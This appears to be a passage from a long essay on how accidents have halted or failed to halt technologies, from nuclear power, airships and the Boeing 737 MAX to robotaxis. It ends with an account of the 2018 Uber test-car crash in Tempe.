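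They also found that the shortage of new reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and that such reactors are more likely to have accidents. Stopping a technology can therefore increase the risk from its older versions.

When *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* was published in 2016, only a handful of econometric studies had examined how accidents affect nuclear policy, so any division of the blame between accidents and economics is rough. The accidents had their clearest effects in Italy, Germany and Japan, where governments closed or idled working reactors. Where nobody was building new reactors, the reasons were largely economic. Hultman and Koomey (2013) likewise point out in *Three Mile Island* that the industry faced serious economic obstacles worldwide before the Fukushima accident in 2011.

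### Reversals and restarts

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. From September 2013 to August 2015 it ran none of them. Reactors then restarted slowly, as each met new safety rules and local politicians consented. TEPCO itself restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in January 2026, almost fifteen years after Fukushima. It was only the fifteenth in the country to return, and many of the others will never run again.

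Other governments have also changed course, though they had few closed reactors to restart. Sweden had planned to close its last reactor in 2010, but that year its parliament voted to allow new reactors on existing sites. Deschenes notes that South Korea paused its phase-out because of worries about energy security. In 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed its 22-year-old phase-out law, and Italy's government approved a bill to permit nuclear power. Germany has kept to its phase-out, and its operators are dismantling the reactors.

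Fear kept Unit 1 at Three Mile Island closed for six and a half years after the 1979 accident. Once restarted, it ran without serious trouble for decades, then closed in 2019 because it was losing money against cheap gas. In September 2024 its owner, Constellation, announced that it would reopen the reactor to sell power to Microsoft.

Permission alone does not bring construction back. When American utilities started building again, in Georgia, the estimate for two reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and work continued only because the federal government promised financial support. Recent Chinese reactors have taken four to six years and cost about $2 billion each, according to Makarin and colleagues. An industry that stops building for thirty years loses the people who knew how to build, which may be the most lasting damage from a halt.

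### Reactors and robotaxis

In 2018 the policy researcher Jack Barkenbus warned that driverless cars could suffer the same fate as nuclear power. The comparison is useful but works better on some points than others.

The comparison between driverless cars and nuclear power is weakest on the size of the worst accident. Chernobyl and Fukushima each emptied whole towns. Robotaxis could do harm on that scale only if a software fault or a hacker made thousands of them fail at once. Regulators should ask about that risk, but a single car misjudging a junction does far less harm. Officials can let a fleet keep running and learn from its small accidents, which nobody would accept with reactors.

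The benefits of driverless cars are also easier to see than those of nuclear power. Electricity from a reactor is no different to the user from electricity from coal, so German households noticed only a slightly higher bill when reactors closed in 2011. If robotaxis disappeared, passengers would lose a ride, and some would complain to their city council. Pedestrians would miss the cars much less.

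Driverless cars can be repaired far more quickly than nuclear plants. After 1979, utilities spent years refitting plants and retraining staff, while Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet at once. This speed helps only if the company understands the fault, because a rushed update can put a new fault in every car. A regulator may also need much longer to check a repair than the company needed to send it.

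The driverless car industry is more fragile than nuclear power was in 1979 because it depends on fewer companies. Dozens of American utilities owned reactors then, and when one had an accident, the others carried on. Waymo runs most of America's robotaxis, so if a regulator suspended Waymo alone, nearly all the rides would stop, even though other companies could still legally offer them.

A parked car can be back on the road the day after the regulator agrees, whereas Unit 1 waited more than six years to restart and TEPCO almost fifteen. But a reactor stays where it is, and its owner can still sell its power decades later. A robotaxi company spends heavily and earns nothing during a suspension. If its investors give up, its engineers leave, and a stop that was meant to be short becomes permanent for that company.

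The harm that driverless cars would prevent is much more visible than the harm from coal that nuclear power could prevent. Police record who died in a road crash and how it happened, while deaths from air pollution can only be estimated with statistical models. Supporters of driverless cars can therefore point to actual victims, which supporters of nuclear power never could. This may persuade people less than it should, because they already think of driving as risky and put up with it, and a pedestrian whom a robotaxi avoids never finds out that a human driver would have hit them.

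The analogy holds best for how organisations behave. Companies and governments ignored warnings, and Soviet officials hid an accident from the people it endangered. A robotaxi company can also ignore warnings or hide an accident, and its quick software updates will not restore the trust it loses. Rivals can also exploit an accident. Taxi and lorry drivers have jobs to lose, as British miners did, and their unions have political contacts.

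Accidents can also get the blame for decisions made for financial reasons. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, yet the accident got most of the blame for the lack of new orders. If a robotaxi company withdraws from a city after a crash, it will be worth checking whether the service was making money there before the crash.

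## Other technologies after their accidents, from the early motor car to the Boeing 737 MAX

Nuclear power stalled for several reasons, so its history alone cannot explain why some accidents halt a technology for years. The number of deaths is a poor predictor of whether that will happen. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, and the aircraft was back in service within two years of the second. A helicopter that toppled over on a Manhattan roof killed five people, and the heliport never reopened. European governments delayed genetically modified crops without any fatal accident. Motor cars stayed in use even though they were killing thousands of Americans a year by the 1920s.

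### The motor car in the 1920s

The historian Peter Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, describes the American city street before the car as a public space where people walked, sold goods from carts and let their children play. Most city people saw the car as a deadly intruder. Norton told the podcast 99% Invisible, in *The Modern Moloch*, that by 1923 cars were killing 17,000 to 18,000 Americans a year, three quarters of them pedestrians.

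Judges and juries mostly sided with pedestrians. According to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, a New York traffic judge said in 1923 that driving was a privilege that the state could limit as it liked or withdraw. Driverless cars are in much the same legal position today.

The most serious attempt to restrict cars came in Cincinnati. About 42,000 people, over a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The law would have kept cars legal but removed much of their advantage over streetcars.

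Almost every organisation in town opposed the plan, including the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. They raised about five times as much money as the supporters, whose whole budget came from one manufacturer who had hit a small boy with his car in 1915. Full-page advertisements warned that the law would build a wall around the city. In November 1923, 92,427 people voted against it and 14,012 for it, according to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*. The governors received only a third as many votes as the petitions had signatures.

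The industry had won easily, but the petition frightened it into changing how people thought about accidents. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the large manufacturers, began sending newspapers blank accident forms. Reporters filled them in, and the Chamber decided who was to blame and sent back statistics for the papers to print. Before the first completed form had come back, George Graham, the manufacturer behind the scheme, announced that pedestrians caused most accidents.

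Motoring groups also spread the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin who did not know how to behave in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking. An automobile club led the campaign for a new traffic code in Los Angeles in 1925, and police there at first blew whistles at offenders so that bystanders would laugh at them. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 124 articles using the word in 1924, more than in all the years up to 1922. That year, a New York magistrate noticed that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents, and he suspected the industry was behind it.

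The industry was willing to mock bad drivers too. The American Automobile Association offered a $25 prize for the best insulting name for them, though the winner, "flivverboob", never caught on. The blame fell on the careless pedestrian or driver rather than on a machine that could do 40 miles per hour through a crowd. Treating each death as somebody's mistake helps explain how Americans came to put up with the toll of human driving. Citing the 94% figure for driver error assigns blame in a similar way.

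Norton's history explains the change in attitudes better than it explains the vote. Cincinnati rejected the governors before the manufacturers' news service existed, so the new statistics cannot have persuaded anyone there. Other historians think that Americans simply preferred to drive, and Norton concedes that newspapers friendly to cars may partly have reflected their readers' views. Pedestrians also gave way because cars were faster and heavier. But Norton has a good case that the tolerance was new. His later article *Four Paradigms* (2015) rejects the idea that Americans of the 1920s were unusually indifferent to road deaths.

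### Hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg*

On May 6, 1937, the German passenger airship *Hindenburg* caught fire while landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, killing 35 of the 97 people on board and one man on the ground. Millions of people saw the fire on newsreels. Until then, commercial zeppelins had made more than 2,000 flights without injuring anyone, according to *The Hindenburg Disaster*, on the history site Airships.net. That is a short record by today's standards, since one of the busiest airports now handles roughly 2,000 flights a day.

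American and German investigators studied the Hindenburg disaster separately and agreed on nearly everything. Knight (1938), in *A Comparative Digest of the Investigations and Findings*, compared their reports for the US government. Both teams concluded that hydrogen had probably leaked near the stern and that an electrical discharge had ignited it, but they favoured different kinds of discharge and neither team could prove its explanation.

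Helium does not burn, so an airship filled with it could not have caught fire in this way, whichever spark was responsible. According to *LZ-130 Graf Zeppelin*, another history on Airships.net, the Zeppelin company modified the *Hindenburg*'s sister ship to use helium and cut the number of passengers from 72 to 40 because helium lifts less than hydrogen.

But the United States had almost all the world's helium. Nineteen days after the fire, five members of the cabinet advised President Roosevelt to allow exports, with safeguards against military use. Roosevelt (1937), in *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export*, called this a sound policy. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, was one of the five, but in 1938, after Germany had annexed Austria, he refused to approve the sale. The law required all six members of a government board to agree, and the other five were in favour, according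 to *Helium Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The heads of the army and navy had told Roosevelt that the gas would have no military importance, but he said he had no power to overrule Ickes. The sister ship flew 30 times on hydrogen but never carried a paying passenger. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had it scrapped in 1940.

(A common story has it that the Americans forced hydrogen on the *Hindenburg* by refusing to sell helium. American officials said in 1937 that they had offered enough of it and that the designers had turned it down because of its cost and weaker lift, as reported in Papers Past's *Use of Helium*.)

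Tom Crouch, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, told Smithsonian magazine in *What Really Felled the Hindenburg?* (2017) that the age of the rigid airship had already passed. Aeroplanes were catching up. Pan American made its first scheduled Pacific crossing in November 1935, before the *Hindenburg* had flown. Yet no airline carried passengers by aeroplane across the North Atlantic until June 1939, and the Zeppelin company kept building airships after the fire, so its managers evidently thought the business could survive. Helium would not have protected their airships from bad weather. The American airship *Akron* used helium and still crashed at sea in 1933, killing 73 men.

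### New York's rooftop helicopters

New York Airways flew passengers from the roof of the Pan Am Building in midtown Manhattan to the city's airports. On May 16, 1977, one of its helicopters was loading passengers with the rotor turning when the right landing gear collapsed. The helicopter rolled over and its blades broke up. Four people died on the roof, and part of a blade killed a fifth on Madison Avenue, 59 storeys below, according to Gothamist's *In 1977, Five Were Killed In Helicopter Accident*.

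Investigators easily identified the cause as metal fatigue in the landing gear. The National Transportation Safety Board sent its *Safety Recommendation(s) A-77-32 and 33* (1977) to the federal aviation regulator two days after the accident. Even the helicopter returned to service. Thirty years later, the trade publication AINonline (2007) described it as the most famous in the fleet of Coulson, a Canadian operator.

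The heliport stayed closed. Its passengers could take a taxi, and New York Airways kept flying from other sites until 1979, when it went out of business after another fatal accident. A stronger landing gear would have made the roof safer, but people on the pavement had no reason to ask for the service back, because they would still have faced some risk, however small, so that a few travellers could save half an hour.

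### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified soya reached European ports in 1996. In the same year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. People therefore put little trust in official assurances about modified food, although nobody had died from eating it and no such death has come to light since.

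The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops from October 1998 to May 2004, because a group of member governments blocked the applications. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then approvals had resumed, mostly for imports.

Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the growing of an approved genetically modified crop without showing that it is dangerous, and more than half quickly did so. European farmers grow only one such crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. European livestock still eat millions of tonnes of imported modified soya a year. Farmers could plant ordinary seed in place of the banned crops, but they had no easy replacement for the imported feed.

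No investigator could have settled this dispute by finding a fault, because nothing had broken. Many opponents disliked that a few companies would control seed, or resented having no say in what they ate. Those objections would have remained even if a company had answered every question about toxicity.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it was there. In *Driverless Motor Vehicles* (2021), Christopher Hart, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, attributes the crashes to inadequate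 design rather than a failure of the automation, because the system could act on information from a single sensor.

Regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. China grounded it the day after the second, most of the world followed, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded it two days after China. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, 20 months later. By then Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and to stop overpowering the pilots. Pilots also had to train for the problem in a simulator. Chinese airlines did not fly the MAX again until January 2023.

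The FAA was not a trusted investigator in 2019, because it had left much of the work of approving the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. European and Canadian regulators therefore carried out their own reviews, which probably reassured people more than another FAA statement would have.

Airlines badly wanted the aircraft back because they had ordered thousands and Airbus, the only other maker of comparable jets, had a waiting list of several years. Boeing's reputation suffered again in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks.

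### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Harm | Who stopped it | How long | Substitute | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor car, Cincinnati, 1923 | 103 deaths in the city that year | Nobody; voters rejected speed governors | No halt | Streetcars, walking | – |
| Hydrogen airships, 1937 | 36 deaths | German operators; then one US official, by refusing helium | Permanent | Ocean liners; aeroplanes from 1939 | Nothing |
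| Rooftop helicopters, New York, 1977 | 5 deaths | Unclear | Permanent | Taxis, other heliports | Nothing |
| Modified crops, EU, from 1998 | No known deaths | National governments | Over 5 years for approvals; many bans on growing remain | Ordinary seed | Approvals resumed in 2004, mainly for imports |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 346 deaths | Aviation regulators | 20 months in the US, almost 4 years in China | Older jets, but too few | New software and pilot training |

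The halt lasted where people could easily do without the technology. Helicopter passengers took taxis and farmers bought other seed, while airlines had no quick way to replace the MAX. Modified soya is the clearest example, because the same governments treated genetic modification differently depending on how hard the modified crop was to replace.

The motor car fits less neatly. Cincinnati had streetcars in 1923, so a substitute existed, but many people and businesses already relied on cars and were organised enough to raise money and win a vote. The airship is the opposite case. Its passengers had nothing as fast for two years, yet the halt lasted, but there were few of them and none had a vote on the helium board. So a substitute matters mainly through its effect on how many people would suffer without the technology and whether they can put pressure on whoever decides.

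When regulators have grounded a technology, as they did the MAX, finding and fixing the cause seems to be necessary for its return. But a known cause or a remedy is clearly not enough. Investigators explained the helicopter accident, and nobody reopened the roof. The Zeppelin company had a remedy that would have prevented hydrogen fires whatever the source of the spark, but Ickes kept the company from using it. Trusted investigators are also of limited help, because they can tell people whether a technology is safe but cannot make them want it back.

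On this reading, robotaxis are for now more like the rooftop helicopters than the 737 MAX, because a passenger who cannot get one can call a car with a driver. That car is more dangerous if the robotaxi companies' figures are right, but people learned to live with its dangers a century ago. Robotaxis will become harder to replace if many people sell their cars or plan their working day around them, and a company that wants protection from a lasting halt has good reason to seek that.

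The cause of an accident may also be harder to fix in a driverless car than in the 737 MAX, where Boeing had one piece of software to correct. Hart argues that aircraft automation gets into trouble far more often because it meets circumstances its designers did not foresee than because it breaks down. Driverless cars could meet such circumstances anywhere on America's four million miles of road, and a company can correct the car's response to one without knowing what the next will be.

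### The accidents nobody remembers

Five cases are too few to separate one influence from another, and they are not a fair sample. The airship and the rooftop heliport are well known because they ended. Anyone who starts with famous bans and looks back for an accident before each one will find it, and may wrongly conclude that accidents usually lead to bans.

To estimate the risk that an accident will stop a new technology for good, one would need to count all serious accidents and find what share led to a lasting halt. If there were 200 such accidents and four led to a permanent ban (both numbers are invented), the risk of a ban after an accident would be 4 ÷ 200 = 2%. Someone who looked at only five of the accidents, including all four that led to bans, would get 80%.

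Many of the missing accidents happened to technologies that were later banned. In March 1966 the right landing gear of another helicopter of the same model collapsed at Los Angeles airport, and a rotor blade hit the window of a waiting area, according to the aviation history site This Day in Aviation. The waiting area happened to be empty, but one technician was seriously hurt. The model went on flying, and eleven years later the same part of the landing gear failed in New York. Airships had stayed in use after much worse losses. The magazine Time counted 25 earlier German airships lost to storms and accidents and six more to unknown causes. In 1936 someone could reasonably have concluded from that list that no crash would end the use of airships.

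The FAA grounded the DC-10 for about five weeks in 1979, after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people. It grounded the Boeing 787 for three months in 2013, after battery fires. Both returned to service, and few people outside the industry think accidents nearly stopped either one.

A smaller bias runs in the other direction. Some inventions probably disappeared after an early accident, before enough people had heard of them for anyone to write their history. Counting them would raise the estimated risk of a halt, though nobody can say by how much. For driverless cars, a fair comparison includes Uber and Cruise, whose programmes ended after crashes, and every company whose cars were back on the road the morning after a crash.

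## 2015 to 2018: The case for putting driverless cars on the road early

Years before any fleet of driverless cars had a crash record worth studying, supporters argued that delaying the cars would lead to more deaths. They had to rely on data about human drivers' mistakes and on models of the future. Their favourite figure, 94%, came from the data on mistakes.

### The last failure in the chain

The 94% figure comes from a two-page fact sheet, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015). Between 2005 and 2007, researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, a sample representing about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash, they normally recorded one *critical reason*, meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, which is often the last thing to go wrong. They assigned 94% of these reasons (give or take 2.2 points) to drivers and about 2%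 each to vehicles and the environment. The rest were unknown.

Of the reasons assigned to drivers, 41% were failures to notice something, often through inattention. Another 33% were bad decisions such as driving too fast, 11% were poor control of the car, and 7% were in a category made up mostly of drivers falling asleep.

Suppose a driver takes a badly designed bend too fast on worn tyres and hits a tree. The researcher records only the last failure, which was the driver's speed, so the headline figure leaves out the bend and the tyres. Road design was recorded as the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes. The researchers also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they would have missed many mechanical faults.

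NHTSA warned in the fact sheet that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. Bryant Walker Smith (2013) had earlier reported, in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, that several NHTSA officials told him they deliberately avoided speaking of causes.

Politicians were less careful with the statistic. Elaine Chao, the Secretary of Transportation, wrote in her introduction to a federal policy on driverless cars that human error was the major factor in 94% of all *fatal* crashes, according to Popular Science. The survey had covered crashes serious enough to need a tow truck and an ambulance call, few of which were fatal. NHTSA's website later made a similar claim to promote automated vehicles. In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, called the statistic misleading and asked the department to drop it, according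 to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. Safety campaigners objected that the statistic gave officials an excuse to neglect road design.

If driverless cars eliminated 94% of crashes, only 6 in 100 would remain and the cars would be about 17 times safer than people. *Autonomous Driving*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists this inference among the myths about the technology. For it to hold, the cars would have to avoid every crash in which a driver's failure was the last event leading to it, and cause none of their own. But the reduction could also exceed 94%, since a car programmed to drive cautiously might avoid some of the crashes that the researchers attributed to ice or glare.

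The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, used the same survey to make a better estimate. In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), its researchers imagined a country in which every car drove itself, saw hazards better than people do and was never drunk or asleep, but otherwise took the same risks as human drivers. Errors of perception alone accounted for 23% of crashes and incapacitated drivers for 10%, so automation would prevent about a third. Preventing the rest would require companies to put safety above speed and convenience. Decisions such as speeding had contributed to about 40% of the crashes.

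An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, replied that the study had wrongly left out speeding and other traffic violations, according to Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020). The group estimated that, with those included, self-driving cars could prevent 72% of crashes.

The two sides looked at the same crashes and disagreed mainly about how companies would program their cars. A company has to decide whether its car keeps to the speed limit when surrounding traffic does not, and whether it slows down beside a crowded pavement when the passenger is late. Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes, which suggests that IIHS's estimate of a third was too pessimistic for a cautious fleet, though IIHS imagined a somewhat different case from a fleet driving among humans.

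### How many miles would prove it

The obvious way to settle the matter was to let the cars drive and count the deaths. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how much driving that would take. By then, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers could still drive a long way without killing anyone, through luck alone. For a rate this small, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is very nearly e^(−rate × n). The usual standard of 95% confidence allows luck a 5% chance, so

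e^(−rate × n) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ rate = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers. A worse fleet would drive that many miles without a death less than one time in 20. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance, while Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, would take about 16 months.

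Even a fleet with half the human death rate could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over the distance and have only a 22% chance of having none. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, even though it would not show that the fleet was dangerous.

Showing that a fleet is modestly *better* than human drivers takes billions of miles, because the two death counts are similar. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. But chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by about its square root, between 6 and 7. The gap of 11 is about 1.6 times that, just enough to show with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer. Slightly bad luck would put the fleet below that threshold, so a fleet that really is 20% better would pass only half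 the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of passing.

Halving the improvement halves the gap between the two counts, so the fleet has to drive roughly four times as far. For an improvement of 5%, it would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

The distances are shorter for injuries and crashes:

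| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if it has none at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures are optimistic because they treat the rate for human drivers as known and fixed. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 since 1994 as cars improved.

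The engineer Phil Koopman has since called the paper dated, partly because the software keeps changing. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, also pointed out on a mailing list for safety engineers that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering human benchmark. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation itself had not dated, and that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years before RAND. Both can be right, because Koopman's points mostly make safety even harder to prove.

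Another participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it. Engineers have good reasons for confidence before the first mile, and road driving only has to add to them. This is a fair criticism of the calculation, but it requires outsiders to trust the company's account of its own precautions.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulation, other tests, pilot studies, and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in, though some uncertainty would remain even with these measures.

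### The cost of waiting

If nobody can be sure in advance how safe driverless cars will be, a regulator has to choose how much safety to require. Kalra and David Groves compared two policies in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). One allows driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer.

The researchers ran their model through 500 possible futures. Over the long term, waiting never saved more lives. At best the two policies came out about even, and at worst waiting cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

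| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10% safer than people | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early driverless cars save few lives. The number saved in a year is roughly the number of people who would otherwise have died, times the share of miles the cars drive, times their safety advantage. Based on the 36,640 deaths in 2025, cars that drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer would save about 180 people a year. Cars that drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer would save about 26,000. The case for early release therefore depends on reaching wide use and high safety sooner. In RAND's example, early release makes the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner, so much of the gain comes from giving them two more decades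 to spread.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, stress that the model does not predict any of this. The user supplies the assumptions and the model works out the deaths. The main ones are:

- **Improvement.** The cars keep getting safer after release. RAND expected this to happen faster with more cars on the road, because the software learns from what they meet.
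- **Upgrades.** The user decides how far improvements reach cars that people have already bought.
- **Adoption.** People take to the cars on a schedule that the user sets in advance.
- **Everything else on the road.** Americans' total mileage changes, partly because of driverless cars, and ordinary cars may become safer too. The safer they become, the fewer lives there are to save.
- **No backlash.** No crash, however shocking, leads people to reject the cars or officials to stop them.

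The first four varied between the 500 futures, but a backlash was not among the model's inputs. Kalra knew this mattered. In RAND's article she says that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry, with potentially the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right threshold probably lies somewhere between the two policies. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that this had not influenced the work.)

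RAND's own example gives a rough idea of how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose early release carries some chance of an immediate backlash that ends driverless cars for good, while late release carries none. Early release then saves more lives on average as long as that chance is below

1 − (580,000 ÷ 1,100,000) = 47%.

Both suppositions favour waiting, since a backlash might be temporary and a nearly perfect car might provoke one too. So in this example the fear of a backlash would have to be very strong to justify waiting. In the futures where the two policies save about the same number of lives, though, even a small risk of a backlash would be enough.

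A different problem is proving that the cars are 10% safer. By the formula in RAND's own 2016 study, this would take about 51 billion miles for deaths and over 700 million for injuries. The blog post *Rand's AV Study* (2017) questioned whether anyone credible could identify the moment when the cars became safer than human drivers. Kalra also named this as an open question. In practice, a regulator who sets the bar at 10% has to rely on a judgement that the cars are probably better, and that judgement may be wrong.

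The average driver is also an odd standard. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock, so a sober and careful driver is much safer than average. Such a driver could be worse off in a driverless car that was only 10% safer than the average driver, even if the country as a whole became safer.

### Barkenbus's advice to slow down

Two months after RAND's report, Jack Barkenbus argued in *To get the most out of self-driving cars, tap the brakes* (2018) that haste could produce the backlash that the model left out. He thought most Americans did not see road deaths as a pressing problem, since they liked driving and believed they were good at it. In his view, officials were therefore offering to solve a problem that did not much worry the public. He also cited a Pew survey in which more than half the public said they would worry about riding in a driverless car.

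Barkenbus expected a steady run of crashes, even minor ones, to confirm these fears. People who had heard that the cars would save lives would feel betrayed when the cars killed people, the press would report this, and politicians would step in. He cited nuclear power and genetically modified crops as technologies whose promoters had rushed ahead despite public fear. He proposed starting with technology that helps human drivers, such as automatic emergency braking, which would save some lives immediately and let people get used to automation.

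The examples of nuclear power and genetically modified crops support the warning less well than Barkenbus supposed. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, and much of the European opposition to modified crops was about corporate control of seed, which a slower introduction would not have changed. His argument about promises is stronger, because a company that tells people its cars will end road deaths makes its own first fatal crash more damaging.

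Starting with driver assistance is also risky, because people may treat it as automated driving. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, running the company's Autopilot software, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway. He had held the wheel for only about 30 seconds during 37 and a half minutes on Autopilot. Emergency braking carries much less of this risk because the driver still does the driving, but people learn very little from it about what it is like to ride in a car with nobody at the wheel.

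### An experiment on public roads

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, tells Brown's story in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He mainly criticizes the habit of treating safety as arithmetic. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told a journalist to "do the bloody math", claiming that Autopilot in every car would save about half a million of the million or so people who die on the world's roads each year. Musk's figure was a guess, but Stilgoe's objections would also apply to a better estimate.

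One is that replacing the driver with software changes other things too. Companies may press cities to repaint their roads, or to keep pedestrians off them, to make driving easier for the software. When a Volvo prototype lost its way in Los Angeles, an executive told the mayor, half joking, that the city needed to paint its roads.

Stilgoe also points out that nobody excuses a plane crash on the grounds that flying is safer than driving. People expect investigators to find out what went wrong, and this is partly why flying became so safe. In Brown's case the investigators could establish that the car had failed to detect the lorry, but not why.

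His remaining objection is that the people who benefit first from the cars are likely to be well off already, while the risks fall on anyone who uses the street. RAND's total of lives saved does not distinguish between the two groups.

All three rest on an idea that Stilgoe takes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, that a new technology is a large experiment whose results nobody can fully know beforehand. The figures in RAND's 2016 study lead to a similar conclusion, that only wide use on public roads could show how safe the cars are. But medical researchers need the consent of the people in a trial, and nobody had asked the pedestrians and cyclists around the test cars. Stilgoe proposes that the matter be decided democratically.

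A city cannot get individual consent, as doctors do, from everyone who crosses the road. But elected representatives can give permission on the public's behalf and attach conditions, such as requiring the company to share what it learns from its crashes. Kalra and Paddock's proposal for pilot studies and revisable rules would fit this approach quite well.

In *Oral evidence* (2022) to the British House of Commons Transport Committee, Stilgoe said that the safety benefits of driverless cars were possible but unproven, and that the government should not presume them.

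In June 2016 someone asked Christopher Hart, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, whether the first fatal crash might end the development of driverless cars. Hart replied that it would get a lot of attention and that there would certainly be fatal crashes. He did not know that Brown had died seven weeks earlier. Development continued after that death, but Brown had bought the car and switched on the software himself, whereas Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in March 2018, was crossing the road on foot.

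## 2018 to 2024: Two crashes that ended two companies' programmes

At 9:58 on a Sunday evening in 2018, an Uber test car travelling at 39 miles per hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated driving system. Five and a half years later, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Neither company develops robotaxis any more, but both programmes continued for more than a year after their crashes, and money was a major reason they ended.

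### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo in which Uber had installed an automated driving system still in development. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

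To predict where an object would go, the software classified it as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then combined the usual behaviour of that class with the object's recent movements. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would probably continue along the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the record of that object's earlier movements. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg did.

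| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
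| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software kept losing the crucial information that she was moving steadily across the road. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

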